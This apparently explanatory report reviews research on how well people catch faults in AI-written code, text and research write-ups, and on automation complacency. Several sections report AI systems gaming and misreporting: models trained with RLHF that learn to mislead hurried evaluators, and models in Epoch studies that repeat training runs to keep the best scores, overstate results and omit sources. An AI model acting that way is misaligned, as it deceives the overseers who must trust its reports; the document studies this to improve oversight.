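The participants approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They weren't simply guessing, but they caught only about half of the incorrect assertions, as someone tossing a coin would, and their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of all assertions are correct, 59% of the ones such reviewers approve will be correct. If a better model gets 95% right, that figure rises only to 96.5% among the assertions they approve.

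One of the functions in the study takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns `True` if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and Murali discuss a faulty assertion about it. Written out in steps, with `ret` standing for the function's result, it works like this:

```python
found = False
for i in numbers:
    for j in numbers:
        if i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold:
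            found = True
assert not ret or found
```

This means that either the result is `False` or the list contains two numbers, i and j, that are closer together than the threshold. The condition `i != j` seems sensible because without it, the assertion would compare each number with itself, and the difference would always be 0.

The assertion is wrong because i and j are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. If the list is [2.0, 2.0] and the threshold is 0.5, the two numbers are 0 apart, so a correct function returns `True`. But the assertion excludes pairs of equal values, and this list has no other pairs, so the condition is false and the program stops with an error. Comparing positions instead of values would fix this.

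The assertion is also incomplete because it passes whenever the function returns `False`, whatever the list contains. The first part of the condition is true in that case, so a function that always returned `False` would always pass.

Only 18% of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion about this function realised that it was wrong. Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging assertions, and found that many compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This works well when a piece is missing. For example, 75% of participants in the main experiment spotted the error when an assertion about another function left out the requirement that the numbers be whole. It works less well for `i != j`, because the piece is there and looks correct. To see the fault, a reviewer has to think of a list with two equal numbers, just as the tester of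 the billing function has to think of a refund.

Reviewers who caught faults took longer than those who missed them. In Kaufman and Murali's study, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly approved one took 97. Dissanayake and colleagues found a larger gap, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time must have gone on repairing the function, which Kaufman and Murali's participants did not have to do.

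Overall, participants judged assertions no more accurately when an English comment described what the assertion checked. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. More experienced programmers were no more accurate than the rest, unlike in the study of coding agents.

### Why 39% is not a general catch rate

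We can't infer what share of AI faults reviewers catch at work from the 39% for silent defects or the 49% for incorrect assertions, because both figures depend on which faults the researchers chose. Participants might have fixed about three-quarters of the silent defects if all six had been like the missing refund, but fewer than one in ten if all six had been like the extra character in `<=`. We don't know how common either kind of fault is in everyday AI code.

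Faults were also much more common in these experiments than most reviewers would expect from a good current model. The agent's first version was wrong in two tasks out of three, and about half the assertions were incorrect. People who rarely see faults may well search less carefully for them, and if so, the figures overstate how often reviewers catch faults in practice.

The tasks were probably also easier because they were small. The brief contained everything participants needed to know about refunds, whereas in a large company the rule might be in another team's code or not written down at all. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. The developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

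Other differences favour reviewers at work. They know the product, can ask a colleague and face the consequences of a mistake. One participant in the coding-agent study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more in a serious case. Most participants were also fairly young and only moderately skilled. A senior engineer reviewing code in a familiar system might do considerably better, but neither experiment tested that.

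### How developers say they check

Interviews and surveys give some idea of whether developers look for faults in ways that could find them. They can't measure how many faults people miss, since people don't know what they have missed.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents often write a plan before starting a task, and the developer can discuss and correct it. Several participants relied heavily on this plan when they reviewed the finished work, assuming that the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the result, and said of the agent's other activity, "I don't care what it does in between."

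Agreeing on a plan can prevent misunderstandings, but the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so it is weak evidence of what the agent then did. As we saw with pull request descriptions, an agent can describe changes that the code doesn't contain. A reviewer who has approved a plan to subtract refunds still needs to find the line that subtracts them.

Developers also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. That position is coherent, but it means people must do all of their reviewing on the tests and notice any missing case, such as a refund. Other participants skimmed the agent's summaries or function names for anything odd.

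Some developers trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

The same developers could be very strict when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, which makes sense when nobody will depend on the result. Strict reviewing takes a lot of work, partly because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so the developer has to read everything again.

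*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. About half of those with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less.

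All but one of the 116 developers said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is little evidence of how often it happens, because a developer who had accepted one faulty function among thousands of good ones would also have said yes. Developers who said they read code more carefully reported accepting such bugs less often, with a correlation of −0.53. This finding is more useful, but it also relies on self-reports, and developers who like to think of themselves as careful may remember fewer bugs.

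Developers sometimes accept code they doubt. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work, and one said that rejecting the output would waste the money spent generating it. He planned to fix any bugs later.

Scientists who write their own programs seem to check even less formally. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI. Asked how they decided whether the output was acceptable, 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The question was open-ended, so some may have done checks they didn't mention. Running a program mostly shows that it doesn't crash, and scientists often write programs to find answers they don't already know, so they may not recognise a wrong one. The researchers' confidence in their checking wasn't reliably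 related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

### Are AI faults harder to see than human ones?

Many developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

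Faults in AI-written code may be harder to spot than those in human-written code. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that people make mistakes for many reasons, such as overload, overconfidence or a misunderstood requirement, and that a reviewer who thinks differently will often notice the mistake. A language model generates likely sequences of words and symbols, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

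Spinellis also points out that a programmer normally has to understand unfamiliar code to change it successfully. With AI, someone can approve a working change without ever having to understand the code.

The argument is plausible, but Spinellis offers no data on how many faults reviewers find. People's mistakes can look normal too, and a human programmer could easily have typed `<=` for `<`. The way AI systems are trained may strengthen the argument. Training rewards code that passes tests and pleases raters, so it should remove obvious faults faster than subtle ones. The remaining faults would then be harder to find on average, even if there were fewer of them.

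Other evidence could point the opposite way. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used automatic analysis tools to compare more than 500,000 pieces of code by human developers and three language models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, which might make it easier to review. It also contained more leftovers, such as unused variables, and more high-risk security weaknesses. But the researchers didn't ask people to find these faults, and the models are at least a year old.

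Several experiments have tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) gave 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code and varied whether a note said the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left, although some may not have noticed it. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers did not compare how many bugs the engineers found with and without the note.

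Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements did not indicate that they read it in more detail. This study also included planted faults but did not measure whether anyone found them.

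In the laboratory experiment reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew that AI had written a piece of faulty code were better at checking and repairing it than those who didn't. The experiment had only 28 participants, all students, but it suggests that labelling code as AI-written can at least sometimes help people find faults.

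All three experiments compared reactions to a label. To find out whether faults in AI-written code are harder to see, researchers would have to compare how many faults reviewers find in similar code written by people and by AI. None of the eight earlier studies that Rahman and colleagues compare with their own made this comparison, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

Planting the same faults in human and AI code would show whether the AI's style makes a given fault harder to notice, but not whether AI systems make subtler mistakes than programmers do. To test that, researchers could give programmers and current models the same tasks, collect the mistakes each group makes, and ask reviewers to find them without knowing who wrote the code.

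## How well do people judge AI-written text and research?

A reviewer who doubts the month function can run it on February 2100 and see what comes out. Nobody can run a paragraph. The closest equivalent is to look up its claims one at a time. Suppose a language model puts this sentence in a history of the calendar:

> Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582. It drops three leap days every 400 years. When Britain adopted it in 1752, crowds rioted in London to get their eleven days back.

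The sentence makes at least four claims. A reader can confirm the two dates and the leap-day rule in any encyclopedia. Nothing in the wording sets the claim about riots apart from these, but historians have found no good evidence that the riots took place. Many older books describe them, so a reader who looks them up may well conclude that they happened.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a model's answers can be partly correct, and that the parts it makes up are written in the same fluent, often confident language as the rest. People can also be fluent and wrong, but they usually need to know something about a subject to write fluently about it, whereas a model can produce polished sentences, headings and references whether or not it has the facts right.

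Long texts make this worse. If a report contains 40 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole report has only about a 45% chance of being free of errors. If exactly one claim is wrong and a reader checks ten at random, the reader has a 25% chance of finding the error.

### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate many answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the raters miss certain errors, the reward model learns to miss them too. Training can then raise the language model's score by making those errors more convincing, without making its answers more accurate.

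Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small models that are now long out of date, but they measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read properly, so the evaluators had to skim.

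In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how evaluators worked and based the reward on that. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

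| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators faced the same questions each time. After training with the reward based on similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers in the reading task, more than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

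Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on programs written after training, even though the group spent slightly longer on those programs (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Changes in the outputs help explain why. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which was easy to notice. After training, they supported one answer throughout, with better-sounding evidence, some of it invented. In the programming task, the untrained model tended to write clearly organised code with mistakes that evaluators knew to look for, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. One evaluator was fully confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's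 tests.

This could happen without any model intending to deceive people, because training kept whatever earned a higher score. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false acceptance rose much less, which is good evidence that the imperfect reward was responsible.

However, the experiment's design made this outcome likely. The paper's list of training data says the reading model was given the question and the two answers, but doesn't mention the passage. The reward model's input doesn't include the passage either. If the list is complete, the model had little chance of learning which answer was right, and could improve its score almost only by arguing better. Similarly, two simple tests can't distinguish a correct program from one that fails on anything complicated. The results therefore show what training does when the reward can't detect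 errors, but not how often developers of current models use such a reward. Developers who reward a model for passing a thorough set of tests are closer to the version of the experiment that went well.

The time limits also matter, because three minutes is very little time to judge a long passage. The researchers didn't test whether evaluators with an hour would have been misled as often.

### Confident wording

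An earlier paper, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that an authoritative tone can hide a text's errors. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests included a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and others included one to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

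| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Responses with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, which is where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious responses really did contain fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims. (These figures leave out responses in which the model refused to answer.)

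In the table, the crowdworkers' impression of accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the accuracy itself. The figures can't establish that people catch fewer than one in ten errors in confident text, as dividing one column by the other would suggest, because the researchers checked only a sample and knew what they were looking for. The crowdworkers also had little time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error, and few of them can have looked up many facts.

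Hosking and colleagues also found that a general bad impression of a response affected how people judged its facts. They sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these responses as factually wrong more often, even though being irrelevant didn't make them any less true.

A separate group rated the overall quality of the responses. Their ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68), and refusals lowered them much more than factual errors did. Training on ratings like these would reward a model for sounding assertive. Llama 2, which had this kind of training, did sound more assertive than other models of similar rated quality, but the models differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training caused the difference.

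Both experiments used old models and hurried evaluators who weren't specialists in the subject, so we can't infer much from their percentages about how many false statements a careful reader would find in an answer from a 2026 model. Models have become more accurate, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Hurried reading is still realistic, though, because plenty of people spend less than three minutes on an AI answer.

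### Citations that nobody looked up

People can accept false AI-written text even when it includes citations, which should make it easier to check by showing exactly where to look. In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted a brief that cited six court decisions a language model had invented. Ibrahim and colleagues use the case to illustrate that skilled professionals can also accept false output that sounds plausible.

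Any lawyer with access to a legal database could have found in a few minutes that the cited decisions did not exist. Nobody checked in time, whereas the evaluators in the reading experiment tried hard and were still misled. The check may have been skipped partly because a citation looks like the result of work. A person who writes down a case name with a volume and page number has usually seen the case, or at least someone's reference to it, but a language model can generate the same details for a case that does not exist.

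A citation can also be wrong in ways that take longer to find. A real decision may not support the point it is cited for, and a checker has to read the decision to find out. Even if it does support the point, it may no longer be good law, or other decisions may conflict with it. Software can catch invented cases by searching a database for each name. This check is useful, but a brief that passes it may still misrepresent every case it cites.

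Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. They used three language models to label incidents in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking, and counted an incident only if all three gave it that label. The number of these incidents grew as AI use spread.

We can't use tallies like this to estimate how often people miss invented citations, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Invented citations are unusually likely to be caught in court, where the opposing side has every reason to look them up and judges put their criticism in writing. An invented source in a company's market report may never be noticed. We also can't turn the count into a rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. A rising count could mean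 that lawyers are checking less, that more of them are using AI, or that more people are looking for invented cases.

### When experts grade the work

Expert reviewers who take their time are much better placed to judge AI-written work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

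One of the faults is an example of what an expert can see in a research result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The number matched the data, so checking it would not have revealed the mistake. To see the mistake, a reader had to know that such limits can cut a model off before it answers, and to ask what the limit had been.

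The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on the index Epoch uses to combine many benchmarks, so a top benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee that an expert will accept the work.

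### Write-ups that overstated the results

A research write-up is especially hard to judge because it describes work the reader didn't see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports another Epoch study, in which models had to invent a training technique and write up their findings. The study compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which human researchers had recently published and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

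Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both write-ups made the methods sound more effective than they were.

When the models were struggling to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. This makes a useless method look useful, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a method has no effect, the average score is 50, and chance typically moves a run about 2 points up or down. The best of ten runs will then average about 53. If the write-up reports only the 53, the reader can't tell that it came from luck.

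Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's didn't mention them. The researchers learned what had happened from the records of the work, in which Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training). They don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

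The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described each mechanism in detail even though it did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence separately might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Newer models caused a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding the human researchers' technique, without mentioning the source. Its training data probably included their paper. A reviewer from a neighbouring field who didn't know the paper might have taken the technique for a discovery.

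### Reviewers who had already answered the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not have copied the answers from the internet. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading AI conference. These reviewers were well prepared to judge the work because they had spent months on the same questions.

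The reviewers rejected both papers. The paper about the personas that language models can adopt received 2 out of 6, and the other received 1. The reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The second paper was about detecting when the data a model receives differ from the data it was built for. The agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Even if the experiments were sound, they couldn't support a claim about every possible signal. David Africa objected that, in the paper on personas, the agent seemed to have picked the traits it studied by hand and one of its measures might be circular.

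Both reviewers also struggled with the writing, even though the researchers had asked the agent to make its papers more accessible. Africa found the text so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. There were so many caveats that a reader couldn't tell which of them mattered, which is almost the reverse of the problem with assertive text.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. It started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical difficulties itself, so the engineering wasn't the problem either. The reviewers found some minor results interesting. An honest paper with working code and reproducible numbers can still fail to answer its question, and it took people who knew the question well to explain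 why this one did.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, which makes it less likely that the choice of system caused them. The second run doesn't rule out bias in the reviews, but the faults the reviewers described are specific enough for other experts to check.

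Ordinary peer review gives much less protection. The AI conference NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about one paper in four, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

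AI makes that inconsistency easier to exploit because another paper costs little to produce. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance and decisions are independent, a developer who submits ten equally weak papers has about an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. The developer can then announce the acceptance and not mention the rejections. In 2025, reviewers for a conference workshop scored one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold. Its developers disclosed all three submissions, but a reader who heard only about the successful one would have a more favorable impression of the system.

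The Epoch studies and the two rejected papers are good evidence that well-prepared experts can find serious faults in AI research, but they don't show how many faults those experts missed. Nobody had planted any errors, so there was no complete list of faults to compare the reviews with, and both rejected papers were weak enough that a few major problems were sufficient to reject them. Reviewers might do much worse with a strong paper that has one wrong number in it. Researchers could test this by planting a few errors in some good AI-written papers, leaving others untouched, and giving both kinds to experts who don't know which is which.

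## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

The reviewers who rejected the two AI-written papers knew the subject well and found many problems. But someone who checks a system that is right 99 times in 100 mostly confirms correct work, and decades of research on cockpits and control rooms suggest that people in this position check less carefully.

Checking a system less because it is usually right is called automation complacency. It overlaps with *automation bias*, which means following a system's advice, or missing what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice. For example, a programmer using an AI tool to review code makes an error of omission by overlooking a missing refund in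 a gym's billing function because the tool didn't flag it. Letting the tool "correct" a line that was already right is an error of commission.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine for failures. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention tends to slip within about half an hour. Someone who no longer does the task by hand also gradually loses the skill needed to notice the machine's mistakes. Shin (2026) applies this to current AI in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, arguing that the person most likely to trust an accurate system is also the least able to recover what it leaves out.

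*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people catch the failures of a machine they are supervising. Forty people used a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer watched the gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the computer caught stayed constant for some participants and switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant computer were catching far fewer of its failures than those whose computer varied.

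Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment of this kind in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. It had 24 adult participants, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant condition, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels, so average reliability was the same in both conditions. Participants had ten seconds to notice each malfunction that the computer missed. After the fourth block, those in the variable condition caught more than 80% of them, while detection in the constant condition stayed low.

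How watchful people were depended on whether the computer's reliability changed, rather than on how high it was. When reliability stayed constant, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were no more watchful than people whose computer missed only 2. The researchers had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and that routine then reinforces it.

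Having other tasks also mattered. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on work with Kathleen Mosier for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, and half had none. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

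| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other averages from the total.) Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid helped more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt on the other 12. An organisation that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but might never notice how badly people handled its failures.

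The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain this result. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

In another experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce both kinds of error on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help with monitoring made no detectable difference to either kind. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. It may be easier to remember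 to question an instruction on the screen than to look for an event nobody has mentioned.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People have limited attention, and they direct it away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. On this account, a person can look straight at a faulty gauge or line of code without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

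### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

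One likely reason is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a shift in searchers' criterion, meaning how suspicious an image has to look before they say "yes".

Such a shift can be reasonable. Suppose an odd-looking construction appears in half of all wrong functions and in 5% of right ones. If half of all functions are wrong, a function with the construction is wrong 91% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, a function with the construction is wrong only 9% of the time, and a reviewer who rejected every such function would mostly reject good code. But a reviewer who learns to ignore the construction will let through some of the few faults.

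Inattention is another reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering would be harder to defend as a sensible policy, since the person still spends the time searching.

The effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It added occasional bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

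No experiment described here has tested the effect on people reading code or prose, and the percentages may not carry over. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like and decides within seconds, while a code reviewer often has to work out what would count as a fault, and can run the code. A test on February 2100 exposes the month function's defect however rarely such defects occur. But the person deciding whether to run that test can still get bored, as can someone checking a report's thirtieth citation after the first 29 were fine. So the direction of the effect probably carries over, but its size is unknown. Researchers could measure it by hiding the same ten faults among 20 functions for some reviewers and among 500 for others.

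If the effect carries over, adding reviewers will help less than it seems to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studied people sorting images of blood cells, points out that people's errors can become correlated when they all see few positive cases. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will together miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults.

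Besides missing things that are rare, people can miss things they aren't looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching carefully for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the scan. A programmer told to look for security holes could similarly overlook a billing error, even if billing errors were common.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

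The flight experiments used simple aids and mostly students. More recent trials have given experienced professionals wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

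Physicians with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Because the trial had no group working without AI, it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of the good advice that the other group received on the same three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, suggests that the bad advice did at least some harm. It reports that incorrect AI recommendations reduced participants' accuracy to significantly below its starting level.

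*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

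Most hospitals would not keep an assistant that is wrong about 30% or 50% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist also got the diagnosis wrong without the AI. The AI's mistake replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one in only 12 observations. Studies that count every agreement with a wrong answer as automation bias will greatly overstate that bias when the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people.

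In another pathology study, however, experts were wrong more often than right when they changed their minds to agree with an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes were right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

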